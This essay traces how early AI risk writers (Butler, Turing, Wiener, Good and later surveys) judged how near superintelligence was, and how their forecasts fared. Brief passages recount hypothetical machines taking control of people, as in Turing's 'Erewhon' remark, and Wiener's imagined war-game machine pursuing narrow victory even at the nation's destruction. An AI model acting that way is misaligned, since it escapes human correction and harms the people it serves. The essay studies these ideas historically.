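# How Near Early AI Risk Writers Thought Superintelligence Was

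## What it means to judge how far off superintelligence is

Superintelligence is a mind much better than the best human minds in practically every field. Since the nineteenth century, writers have warned that machines might reach that level and then endanger people, and most of these writers also judged how close the machines of their day were to it. Some named a date. Several of those dates have passed, and others are a few years away. People now cite both kinds in arguments about the pace of AI, sometimes as proof that such forecasts are always too early. Anyone using these dates as evidence needs to know what each writer was claiming, and a single text often contains several claims.

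In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good made two judgments that seem hard to reconcile. He wrote in the introduction that the design of such a machine was "certainly still in the early stages", but in the conclusions he called it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

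Good's two remarks are consistent. In the introduction, he makes a stage judgement, a claim about how far machines have come and what is still missing. He had no blueprint, and he thought the machine would probably need millions of units working in parallel and something to match the "near magic" of human recall. In the conclusions, he makes a timeline forecast, a claim about when a given level of ability will arrive. Someone could believe that the work was at an early stage in 1965 and would still succeed by 2000 if they expected rapid progress in between.

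Good also thought it "fairly probable" that anyone able to build a machine of ordinary human ability could build an ultraintelligent one, far cleverer than a person, "at double the cost". He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, the new machine would design better ones, and machine ability would then grow rapidly in an "intelligence explosion".

Each of these claims can be right or wrong independently of the others. No ultraintelligent machine existed by 2000, so the forecast expired unfulfilled. (A forecast is open until its stated date and expired after it.) The stage judgement looks right, though cautious. The claim about doubling the cost went untested, because nobody in the twentieth century built a human-level machine from which to measure the extra cost.

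Writers still tend to combine claims about when human-level AI will arrive with claims about when superintelligence will, since anyone who thinks the step between them is short will treat a date for one as nearly a date for the other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the two claims separately in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He estimated when computers would match the brain's processing power and when neuroscience would supply the principles for the software, which are both questions about human-level AI. He then argued that superintelligence would follow soon after. A reader who accepts his hardware dates but rejects that last step will reach a different date for superintelligence, and we can't use data on computer speeds to decide which of them is right.

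### What the machine has to do

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Bostrom's superintelligence is "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. The two standards are close, but Good's is slightly stricter because "all" leaves no field in which people keep an edge. Bostrom's is less restrictive about materials, allowing a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) notes that authors often use the two terms interchangeably, and tries to separate them by making a capacity for self-improvement part of the meaning of "ultraintelligence". Good inferred that capacity from his definition rather than including it.

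Human-level AI, meaning a machine that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, is a much lower bar than superintelligence. It is also vaguer, since people differ. Müller and Bostrom surveyed AI researchers and theorists in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), and avoided the phrase "human-level AI" because it "generates resistance". They asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that can practise most human professions at least as well as a typical human. One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) used the same label in a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers but set the bar far higher, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

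Many researchers now use the terms AGI (artificial general intelligence) and ASI (artificial superintelligence). *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), places AGI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. To count as ASI, a system must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. Bostrom compared superintelligence with individual human brains, so a machine could meet his definition and still fall well short of DeepMind's. He explicitly denied that a company or the scientific community counts as a superintelligence, partly because nobody can hold a conversation with one.

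| Term | Source | What the machine must do |
|---|---|---|
| Ultraintelligent machine | Good | Far surpass every intellectual activity of any person |
| Superintelligence | Bostrom | Be much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field |
| High-level machine intelligence | Müller and Bostrom | Carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human |
| High-level machine intelligence | Grace and colleagues | Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
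| AGI | Genewein and colleagues | Match the median human on most cognitive tasks |
| ASI | Genewein and colleagues | Outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks |

Forecast dates depend heavily on which threshold is being forecast. Respondents to the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but when asked about automating every occupation, which seems nearly the same event, they gave a date of 2116. The researchers could not explain the gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, argues that much apparent disagreement about timelines comes from definitions. In discussing this 69-year gap, however, the report mistakenly attributes to the 2023 survey Müller and Bostrom's wording, which refers to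 most professions and a typical human. The report also distinguishes between when a capability first exists in a laboratory, when it is widely used, and when it visibly changes the economy. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

Adding a few years to a date for human-level AI does not give a date for superintelligence. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median answers were a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040, and a 75% chance that machines greatly better than every human in most professions would exist within thirty years after that. If one person held both beliefs, and the length of the gap did not depend on when it started, the chance of superintelligence by 2070 would be at least 0.5 × 0.75, or about 38%. How much higher it would be depends on how fast high-level machine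 intelligence would improve if it arrived after 2040, which cannot be worked out from either number.

Definitions now matter in practice because people disagree about whether human-level AI already exists. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has suggested that some commercial models already amount to a kind of AGI, and has pointed out that the company's model Claude codes about as well as its top engineers. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a different standard, the abilities of a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57 percent on that scale, with long-term memory among its worst deficits. Amodei probably had newer models in mind, but the two standards would differ even if applied to the same model. The central complaint of *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) is that the same system can count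 as AGI under one test and not under another. For the same reason, whether an old forecast of "human-level AI" proves correct can depend on which definition is used when its date arrives.

### Where the dates came from

The early writers drew on four kinds of evidence, usually on more than one at once.

The most direct evidence was what existing programs could do. By the late 1950s programs could play chess and checkers and prove theorems, and Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, counted their "limited success" in favour of an artificial brain. How much such a feat proves depends on whether the skill represents intelligence in general. The young AI scientists of the 1950s and 1960s believed that anyone who got to the essence of great chess would have reached the core of human thought, according to a history of the field quoted by Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed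 past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. By 1982 a journalist at *Fortune* was describing the "first-step fallacy", the mistake of treating a simple working program as the first step towards a thinking machine.

A brain-computation estimate instead gives the target, which is the number of computer operations per second (ops) that would match a human brain. The simplest method is to multiply the number of neurons by the number of synapses on each neuron and the number of signals that cross each synapse per second. Bostrom got about 10¹⁷ ops this way. He also quoted a figure a thousand times lower, 10¹⁴ ops, which the roboticist Hans Moravec had reached by scaling up an estimate for the retina.

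An estimate of the brain's computing power gives a date only when combined with an extrapolated trend, chiefly Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. The two brain estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, or about ten doublings, which at eighteen months each amounts to fifteen years. Trends also end, and Bostrom gave Moore's law little predictive power beyond the next fifteen years or so. A bigger weakness is that the calculation covers only hardware. Human-level AI would arrive when computers match the brain's raw speed only if the software were ready by then.

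Lists of milestones divide the path to superintelligence into steps. Good proposed one in 1962, which Muehlhauser reprints: build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then of a baby, then of "the baby Newton and better". But the order of the steps is itself a forecast. The researchers in the 2023 survey expected that a machine would be able to wire a new house 17 years later, and to solve long-standing mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, 27 years later. Three years after the survey, Genewein and colleagues listed among AI's achievements a proof of finite-time blowup for the forced Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

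### How to read a date

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found it hard to learn much, in part because forecasters often wrote too imprecisely to judge and rarely put a number on their confidence. Good's "more probable than not", for example, could mean 51% or 95%. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better. For the year 2000, Good scores 0.26 if he meant 51%, about what a person who answers 50% to everything would get, and a much worse 0.90 if he meant 95%.

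Forecasters who give numbers mostly give a median, the year by which the chance reaches 50%. Half the probability lies after that year, so if the event hasn't happened by 2041, that is only weak evidence against a median of 2040. The spread matters as much as the median. In the survey by Müller and Bostrom, the median answers were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. Respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000, so very late answers pulled the mean for the 50% point up to 2081, four decades after the median. Both averages exclude respondents who ticked "never", as 16.5% did for the 90% point.

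A forecast quoted without its conditions can sound more confident than it was. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or roughly 13 to 30 years, "if it is done during the next 100 years". He thought that condition merely "odds on". If "odds on" meant 60%, and he was 80% sure of the range provided the condition held, then he gave success within the range a probability of only 48%. The forecasts in both surveys were also conditional, since respondents were told to assume that scientific work would continue without major disruption.

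The way a question is asked can change the forecast, even when the target stays the same. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents to name a year for each of several probabilities, and their answers put the 50% point 17 years ahead. They asked others to name a probability for each of several years, and those answers put it 34 years ahead. Nobody knows which form is more accurate. A writer who volunteers a date also uses one form or the other, usually without noticing.

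A writer may also argue for a date without believing in it, as Bostrom did when he outlined "the case for" superintelligence by about 2033 and later explained that he gave it less than a 50% chance. Some famous forecasts also differ from what people remember. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep their advantage in jobs that need flexible handling of rough surroundings or face-to-face contact, so it is doubtful that he meant human-level AI. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it.

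### Who the early writers were

"Early AI risk writers" here means people who wrote before 2015 that machines might surpass humans and that this could be dangerous. They include the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler, the computing pioneer Alan Turing, the founder of cybernetics Norbert Wiener, Good, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Bostrom. The term also covers a few people whose estimates these writers relied on, such as Moravec and the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. Simon and other AI researchers appear mainly for comparison.

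The later writers on this list were connected to one another. Of 65 published AI forecasts that Muehlhauser sorted, 18 came from one close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, many of whom were on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4. Yudkowsky belonged to this circle, and contractors working with the institute he co-founded assembled the collection of forecasts. Bostrom took his lower figure for the brain from Moravec. Where several of these writers give similar dates, some of the agreement probably comes from shared sources, so it is weaker evidence than the same number of separate estimates would be.

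## Samuel Butler, Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, 1863 to 1960

Turing and Wiener both cited the novelist Samuel Butler when they wrote about machines taking control from people. The machines Butler knew were steam engines and watches. In 1863 he was a young sheep farmer in New Zealand and had got a copy of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after arriving, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about machines and evolution. That June *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the name Cellarius. In it he treated machines as a new kingdom of life and asked where their development would end.

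### Butler's argument from speed

Butler compared the lever, the simplest machine, with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day. He wrote that machines had made "gigantic strides" while animals and plants progressed slowly. People were also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and he expected this power to do for machines what intellect had done for humans. He thought people would eventually be to machines as horses and dogs were to people. The machines would probably treat people well, since they would still need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones.

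Butler rewrote and enlarged the letter in 1865, as he recalled in a later preface to *Erewhon*, his satirical novel of 1872. In the novel the argument appears as *The Book of the Machines*, a treatise by a scholar in an imaginary country. The scholar admits that existing machines are harmless and fears only "the extraordinary rapidity" with which they are changing. He answers the objection that machines have no minds by noting that the earth was once a hot, lifeless ball, and that anyone who saw it then would have thought conscious beings impossible. A machine's lack of a mind today is therefore weak evidence that later machines will lack one. He also doubts that people will keep up, because he sees no matching advance in human powers.

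This gives an order of events but no date. When machines would overtake humans depends on how far behind they started and how much faster they improve, and Butler measured neither. His scholar's only figures are twenty million years for conscious life, assumed "for the sake of argument", and a thousand years of rapid progress for machines. If machines had covered half the distance to human intelligence in those thousand years, they would need another thousand at the same pace. If they had covered 1% of it, they would need 99,000 years, and if they had covered 0.01%, about ten million. All three answers fit within the twenty million further years that the scholar allows the world. Butler is just as vague in the letter, where he calls the outcome "simply a question of time".

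Butler's argument has a second gap. The progress he could see was in power, precision and compactness, and a machine can improve in all of these for centuries without getting any nearer to thought. By his own account, usefulness to people shaped machines as natural selection shaped animals, so machines would acquire minds only if people found that useful. His argument still supports a narrower but good point, that the weakness of present machines does not show that danger is distant unless we also know how fast they are changing.

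It is also unclear how much of this Butler believed. The letter ends by demanding "war to the death" against every machine, and he soon published a second article that looked at machines from a different point of view. He also worked that article into the novel.

### Turing's fifty years

Turing (1950) listed the machine chapters of *Erewhon* in the bibliography of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. Unlike Butler, he predicted what a machine would be able to do and by when. In his "imitation game", now called the Turing test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Turing believed that in about fifty years it would be possible to program a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits to play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five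 minutes of questioning.

The machine would therefore need to fool the interrogator only three times in ten. Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, notes that some later writers reversed the figure and had Turing predicting that machines would succeed 70% of the time. An interrogator who guessed would be right half the time, so Turing allowed for people doing noticeably better than chance.

Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view, but he did estimate how much storage a machine would need. Estimates of the brain's capacity ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He favoured the lower end, and thought that the brain used most of its capacity for visual impressions and very little for the higher kinds of thinking. He therefore expected 10⁹ digits to be enough to play the imitation game, "at any rate against a blind man". That was nearly 6,000 times the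 capacity of the computer at Manchester, where he worked, which held about 174,000 digits. He did not think that computers needed to be faster, since their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

Turing thought the main thing missing was the program. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he reckoned that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket". Filling 10⁹ digits of storage at that rate would take a million working days, or about 46 years for sixty people working every day. He thought "some more expeditious method" desirable, and proposed programming something like a child's mind and then educating it. He had already tried this and taught a machine a few things, but his teaching method was too unorthodox for him to count the experiment a success.

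By 2000, computers had the storage Turing had predicted, but nobody had written a program that could play the imitation game as well as he expected. His figure of 10⁹ binary digits is 125 megabytes, roughly the working memory of a good home computer that year.

### What he said in 1951 and 1952

The imitation game tests whether a machine can pass for a person, so Turing's fifty-year forecast was not about superintelligence. He discussed that in two talks. In one, the BBC broadcast *Can Digital Computers Think?* on 15 May 1951, he said that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people kept it subservient, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he said, the human species would feel greatly humbled. If this danger came at all, it would "almost certainly be within the next millennium". He called it "remote but not astronomically remote". Nothing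 that has happened since counts against this forecast, which allows a thousand years.

Turing gave the other talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, at about the same time on the BBC discussion programme *The '51 Society*. *Irony with a Point* quotes his claim that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*. Copeland calls this "comic-strip stuff", but he also credits Turing with seeing what computers might become when the only ones that existed were tiny. Turing's two remarks are consistent if most of the wait comes before machines can think and very little comes after. Good later reached a similar view through a different argument, his intelligence explosion.

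In January 1952 Turing discussed thinking machines on the radio with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. He now described a test in which a machine had to convince a "considerable proportion" of a jury with no expertise in machines that it was a man. Newman supposed that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance "with no questions barred", and Turing replied, "Oh yes, at least 100 years, I should say."

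Within two years, Turing had given both 2000 and some time after 2052 as dates. Copeland argues that the two forecasts concern different levels of success. The 1950 forecast required the machine to fool the interrogator in three out of ten five-minute games. Copeland takes the 1952 remark to mean that judges would be wrong as often as they are when a man pretends to be a woman, which was the comparison Turing had used to introduce the game. This is a sensible reading, but Copeland had to supply the standard himself, because Turing gave no pass mark or time limit on the radio. Newman's phrase about questions cannot explain the difference alone, since the 1950 game also let the interrogator ask about almost anything.

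Turing's forecast from May 1951 is harder to reconcile with the other two. He said that by the end of the century it would probably be possible to program a machine so that it was "extremely difficult to guess" whether a man or a machine was answering. That sounds much closer to the 1952 standard than to the 1950 one, but it has the earlier of their two target dates. Perhaps he was imagining a short oral examination, to which he compared the test, or perhaps he had become more cautious in the eight months between the broadcasts.

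The others in the discussion were more doubtful about machines. Jefferson complained that since Descartes people had been promising an artificial man within a few years, "perhaps 3 or 4 or maybe 50". Newman's hardware forecast was the most cautious in the discussion and the least accurate. He thought it most unlikely that engineers could ever make computers more than a thousand or two times faster than they were in 1952, but an ordinary laptop is now millions of times faster.

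### How the forecasts turned out

Turing's 1950 forecast was for about 2000. In January of that year, Dartmouth College hosted the Loebner Prize, an annual competition based on the Turing test. Copeland reports that judges mistook a human for a computer ten times and never mistook a computer for a human. The format was harder for machines than Turing's, because judges met the contestants one at a time and could call all of them machines, but the result was still far below the three in ten successes he had forecast.

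In 2014, 10 of 30 judges at the Royal Society in London took a chatbot called Eugene Goostman for a human after five-minute conversations. Taken literally, this met the terms of Turing's prediction fourteen years late. I would not put much weight on the result, because a program that fooled a quarter of judges on average would fool at least 10 of 30 about one time in five. Goostman was also presented as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave the judges a reason to excuse its poor English and the gaps in its knowledge.

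*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, a 2025 paper by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, provided much better evidence. Interrogators exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then judged which was the person. They were right only 27% of the time when OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had been told to play a young, slangy internet user, and 64% of the time when it had not. Both results are within Turing's limit of 70%. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turns the user's remarks back into questions, fooled 23% of interrogators. That is seven points short of the 30% needed to meet Turing's limit, which suggests that he set a low threshold.

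Turing's storage estimate looks less good. Interrogators took Meta's Llama 3.1 for the human 56% of the time when it had a persona. That model has 405 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. At sixteen binary digits each, they take up about 6.5 × 10¹² digits, some 6,500 times the 10⁹ Turing allowed. A smaller model might also pass, so this does not prove his estimate was too low. But he was right to want an alternative to sixty programmers. Developers train these models on examples, which is closer to his idea of education than to writing the program by hand.

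The 1952 forecast is wrong if a machine passes the test before 2052, and on Copeland's reading one may already have done so. If a man imitated a woman perfectly, judges could only guess and would be wrong half the time; judges were wrong about GPT-4.5 more often than that. The main doubt is whether the test was long enough, since five minutes allows only a handful of questions and the 1952 discussion set no time limit. A long interview would be a fairer test of what Turing and Newman had in mind. Even so, Turing's 1950 forecast was probably about 25 years too early and his 1952 forecast decades too late.

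### Wiener and Samuel

Wiener, whose field of cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines, took up Butler's warning in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a May 1960 article in *Science*. He wrote that many people dismissed Butler because they assumed a machine could produce only what people had put into it. Wiener thought this assumption had been safer when machines supplied only power. He claimed that machines could already overcome some of their designers' limitations, which made them both useful and dangerous. He gave no date for when they might surpass people more generally.

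Wiener's evidence included a checkers (draughts) program by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM. The program looked several moves ahead and scored each position with a weighted sum of board features, such as the number of pieces on each side. It then adjusted the weights whenever a deeper search gave a different score. Samuel had reported in 1959 that a computer could learn in eight or ten hours of play to beat the person who wrote its program.

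Wiener worried mainly about speed. People can in principle criticise and correct what a machine does, but if it acts much faster than they can follow, their correction may come too late. They would then depend entirely on having given it the right goal at the start. He imagined a machine that learned to fight a nuclear war by playing war games scored on a narrow definition of victory, and that pursued this victory even if it meant the nation's destruction.

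Samuel replied in *Science* that September, adding "A Refutation" to the same title. He argued that a machine has no will, and that its apparent intentions are either the programmer's or derived from the programmer's by rules the programmer wrote. He said learning did not change this, because the programmer had also specified how the machine should learn. Turing had already answered a version of this argument in his May 1951 talk. He agreed that a machine does only what people order it to do, but saw no reason to suppose that they know what the consequences will be.

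Wiener was right that a machine had outdone its maker, as Samuel's own results prove. But Samuel was nearer the truth about the danger from the machines of 1960. His program could play only checkers, he had chosen the features it used, and anyone could stop it between moves. He did not refute Wiener's argument about speed, however, because a machine without a will could still be dangerous if it pursued a badly chosen goal too fast for anyone to step in.

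Samuel allowed one possible exception. Some researchers hoped to build networks of artificial neurons without specifying their internal connections in advance, and he accepted that such machines might behave unpredictably. He saw no threat from them yet, because the largest that anyone could build were closer in size to a flatworm's nervous system than to a human brain. He wrote that if these networks ever became practical, as they since have in models such as GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1, people would need to examine them much more closely than he or Wiener had.

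## I. J. Good, 1959 to 1970

Samuel was not worried about networks of artificial neurons, because the largest were still tiny. Good had already lectured on them at IBM, Samuel's employer, in December 1958, while working for Britain's Royal Naval Scientific Service. His topic was the perceptron, a network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped would learn to tell shapes apart without detailed programming. IBM printed the lecture in June 1959, and in its closing pages Good made the first of four forecasts about machine intelligence. The film-maker James Barrat recounts in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Good and Turing had discussed intelligent machines during the war, when both were breaking German codes at Bletchley Park.

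### Four dates in eleven years

In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain was 20 years away, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range of about 1972 to 1989, with 1979 as the central date. Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, he gave a single year, 1978, for a longer series of events that ended with machines tackling the hardest problems of science. That year is exactly twenty years after the IBM lecture, so it was probably the same guess restated. In 1965 he wrote only that an ultraintelligent machine was more probable than not within the twentieth century. In a 1970 paper quoted by Muehlhauser (2016), he expected the machine "c. 1994 ± 10".

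| Published | What would arrive | When | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | About 1972 to 1989, if within a century | 13 to 30 |
| 1962 | Machines that cause explosive progress in science | 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | By the end of 2000, more probably than not | Up to 35 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1984 to 2004 | 14 to 34 |

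None of Good's four forecasts came true, and the last of them expired in 2004. In the 11 years between his first forecast and his last, his central date for the machine moved 15 years later, so his estimate of the time remaining grew from 20 years in 1959 to 24 years in 1970.

The 1965 forecast gives only a latest date, but Good had almost certainly dropped 1978 by the time he wrote it. He expected that what people and computers could achieve together "by say 1980" would persuade donors to give large grants for further development. Nobody would need those grants if the ultraintelligent machine had arrived in 1978. Good finished the paper's first draft in April 1963, so he seems to have given up the 1978 date within about a year of publishing it.

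Good thought the first useful artificial brain and the first ultraintelligent machine would arrive almost together, because he doubted that any mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size". He expected people to then pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many superb ones. The mathematician John von Neumann had used the same phrase in 1949 for the size above which machines could build others more complex than themselves, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline Muehlhauser posted as lukeprog (2012).

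Good seems to have been wrong that a machine had to reach a critical size before it became useful. Language models became useful to millions of people while they were still far from ultraintelligent. If they count as a useful artificial brain, it took more than sixty years to arrive, over twice the upper end of his 1959 range. Good might have welcomed being wrong. He thought it especially important to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, because that would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

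### What programs could do

Good based his judgement of what stage AI had reached partly on programs that played checkers and proved elementary theorems. Some of the proofs were better than any the programmers would have thought of. For example, a program proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by showing that the triangle matches its own mirror image. Good conceded in 1962 that programs had not yet produced much really original thought. But programmers could now change a program in minutes instead of weeks, and he expected work on artificial intelligence to grow exponentially for about the next eight years.

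The evidence for neural networks was much weaker, as Good knew. Rosenblatt had said that his latest mathematical work on the perceptron replaced his earlier work but was also incorrect. Nobody had properly reported the experiments, and Good had heard only a rumour that a perceptron could tell squares from circles. He suggested that it might do so in a rather unimpressive way, by seeing so many squares that any new one would cover nearly the same area as an old one. His list of Rosenblatt's contributions began with the choice of a good name and the publicity that had helped bring in a $100,000 grant.

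These networks were also very small. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, put the largest simulated ones at a few thousand neurons, in an article that Muehlhauser quotes. Good suggested in his 1965 monograph that if mathematics could not settle how such a network would behave, researchers might experiment with one of 50 by 10,000 by 10,000 neurons, though they would try smaller ones first. That is five billion neurons, which was his figure for the human cortex and roughly a million times as many as anyone had simulated. Shannon expected nothing spectacular from this work for a decade or two unless neurophysiology made a breakthrough, and he thought that machines cleverer than people were a long way off, if they came at all. He and Good were looking at the same machines, so they disagreed about how fast later progress would be.

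### The lizard and the ape

Good thought the main problem was the first step on his 1962 list, a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He added that this machine would be totally unable to play checkers. A program could already play checkers, so he was saying that skill at the game is a poor measure of machines' progress. By "latent intelligence" he seems to have meant what a design could do if someone made it bigger, because he wrote that a small brain handicapped the lizard.

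Good based his argument on evolution, which took billions of years to produce a human baby, with only the last million in human form. If the total was three billion, the human part was about 0.03%. If the time each stage took reflects its difficulty, nearly all the difficulty came before humans existed. Good therefore expected that a machine with a baby's intelligence would cost many times as much as one with a lizard's but would need no comparable discovery, and that a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than an ordinary baby. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

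This last step would set off the intelligence explosion. Good had already described it in 1959, and in his notes he traced the idea to a book review he wrote in 1951. In 1965 he used the idea to answer B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because the usual method of making human brains was easier. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but argued that an ultraintelligent one, at perhaps twice the cost, would repay the expense by designing its successors.

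Two problems weaken Good's argument about evolution. Evolution spent much of the time before the first lizard on cells, digestion and limbs, which an engineer designing a mind can mostly ignore. Good had also argued in 1959 that engineers could work faster than evolution because evolution is "extremely wasteful and blind". If so, the time evolution spent on a stage may reflect waste as much as difficulty.

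The claim about Newton has better support, because Newton's brain was built from the same materials as everyone else's and cannot have been many times larger. This shows that differences among people need not be expensive. It is much weaker evidence about the cost of going beyond every person who has ever lived, because there is no natural example of that. Good offered no calculation to show that doubling the cost would be enough.

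By 1965 Good was writing that most of the struggle would be to build a machine with the intelligence of an ape. A baby starts by learning to recognise objects and the sounds of speech, and Good found this more remarkable than anything the child does later. He still thought the final steps were easy, but he now counted the progress from a lizard's intelligence to an ape's as part of the difficult work. He did not explain the change, but it fits with his dropping the 1978 date.

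### Neurons, speed and the missing date

Good's quantitative evidence came from anatomy. In 1959 he put the number of neurons at about five billion in the cerebral cortex and about ten billion in the whole brain (the modern count is 86 billion). Each cortical neuron, by his figures, had 20 to 80 dendrites, the branches that receive signals. He treated these numbers as an argument against early success, because no machine had nearly as many parts.

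Good's argument on the other side was speed. A neuron needs about a thousandth of a second to recover after firing, so it can fire at most about a thousand times a second. Good thought electronic parts might be a million times faster within ten years, which would mean a billion pulses a second by about 1969. In 1965 he wrote that large computers would "surely" reach that rate by 1980. A single part can run faster than a whole computer, so the two predictions differ, but the second was still far too early. The Cray-1, a leading supercomputer of the late 1970s, ran at 80 million cycles a second, and ordinary desktop processors reached a billion in 2000.

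If one part is a million times faster than a neuron, it might do the work of a million neurons in turn. Ten thousand parts would then be enough for a brain of ten billion neurons. This is presumably why Good wrote in 1962 that he might have overestimated the cost.

He was less hopeful about this shortcut in 1965, when he took account of synapses, the junctions between neurons. He estimated that each neuron had thousands of them. With 2,000 each, five billion neurons would have 10¹³ synapses, and a computer processing them one at a time, at a billion a second, would need almost three hours to process them all once. Good concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units working at the same time. He was not certain, because neurons are unreliable and the brain may do a lot of extra work to compensate, which a machine with reliable parts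 could skip.

Good also weighed less numerical considerations. He admitted that the very long time and very wide area over which evolution had worked might outweigh its wastefulness, and that it might even be easier to make life from chemicals than to make an artificial brain. But people can examine their own conscious thoughts, a help that a chemist trying to create life doesn't have.

The neuron counts suggest how big the machine must be, and the forecasts of component speed suggest when suitable parts might exist. They don't give a date for the machine itself, because they don't indicate how long it would take to work out the design, which Good considered the main problem. He made his 1959 guess because anyone deciding how much to spend on artificial brains had to estimate the chance of success, and he introduced the 1962 date with the words "for what it is worth".

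### The price of a brain and the value of a Keynes

Good was unusual among early writers in estimating what the machine would cost. In 1959 he suggested $100 million for one good enough to start designing better ones. In 1962 he put the cost at 10 to the power 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, or about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion. The central estimate works out to five cents per neuron for ten billion neurons. By 1965 he was allowing $10 for each artificial neuron, or $100 billion to simulate a whole brain.

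The estimate rose 200-fold, from five cents to ten dollars. Some of the increase may come from a change in the question, because simulating every neuron could take a more elaborate machine than intelligence requires. Even so, Good had come to think that the most direct route was far beyond any likely budget.

The economist C. F. Carter had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and Good called this amount a keynes. He doubted that the budget would exceed about a thousandth of it, a "millikeynes", before the machine existed. That was £100 million, or some $280 million at the exchange rate of the time, and less than a three-hundredth of the cost of simulating a brain. He suggested that an ultraintelligent machine would be worth a million keyneses, because it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely.

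On these figures, the machine's value would be a billion times the project's cost, so the project would be worth funding even with a one-in-a-billion chance of success. Because the argument works at such long odds, it gives no indication of how close the machine is. It also assumes that the machine would be beneficial. Good noted that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine's value might be hugely negative, in which case the same arithmetic is a reason not to build it.

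### The machine he had in mind

Good expected a hybrid machine. In 1959 he described a general-purpose computer joined to networks with partly random connections. The computer would do the kinds of thinking that people had fully analysed and the networks would do the rest, much as he supposed the conscious and unconscious minds divide the work. According to Barrat, Good said late in life that he had thought neural networks as likely as programming to lead to an intelligent machine. By 1965 the network had become the main part of his design, with a large computer and a multimillion-dollar store of information "at its beck and call".

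Today's leading systems look much like this. Each is built around a very large artificial neural network that can run ordinary programs and search stores of documents. Developers start the network with random connection strengths, as Good advised, though for a different reason. He thought a large enough random network would already contain every smaller network it might need. The hardware is ultraparallel too. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on as many as 16,000 graphics processors at once, each with thousands of arithmetic units. These chips communicate mostly through wires and optical fibres, and nobody has needed the tiny radio transmitters Good proposed for linking artificial neurons.

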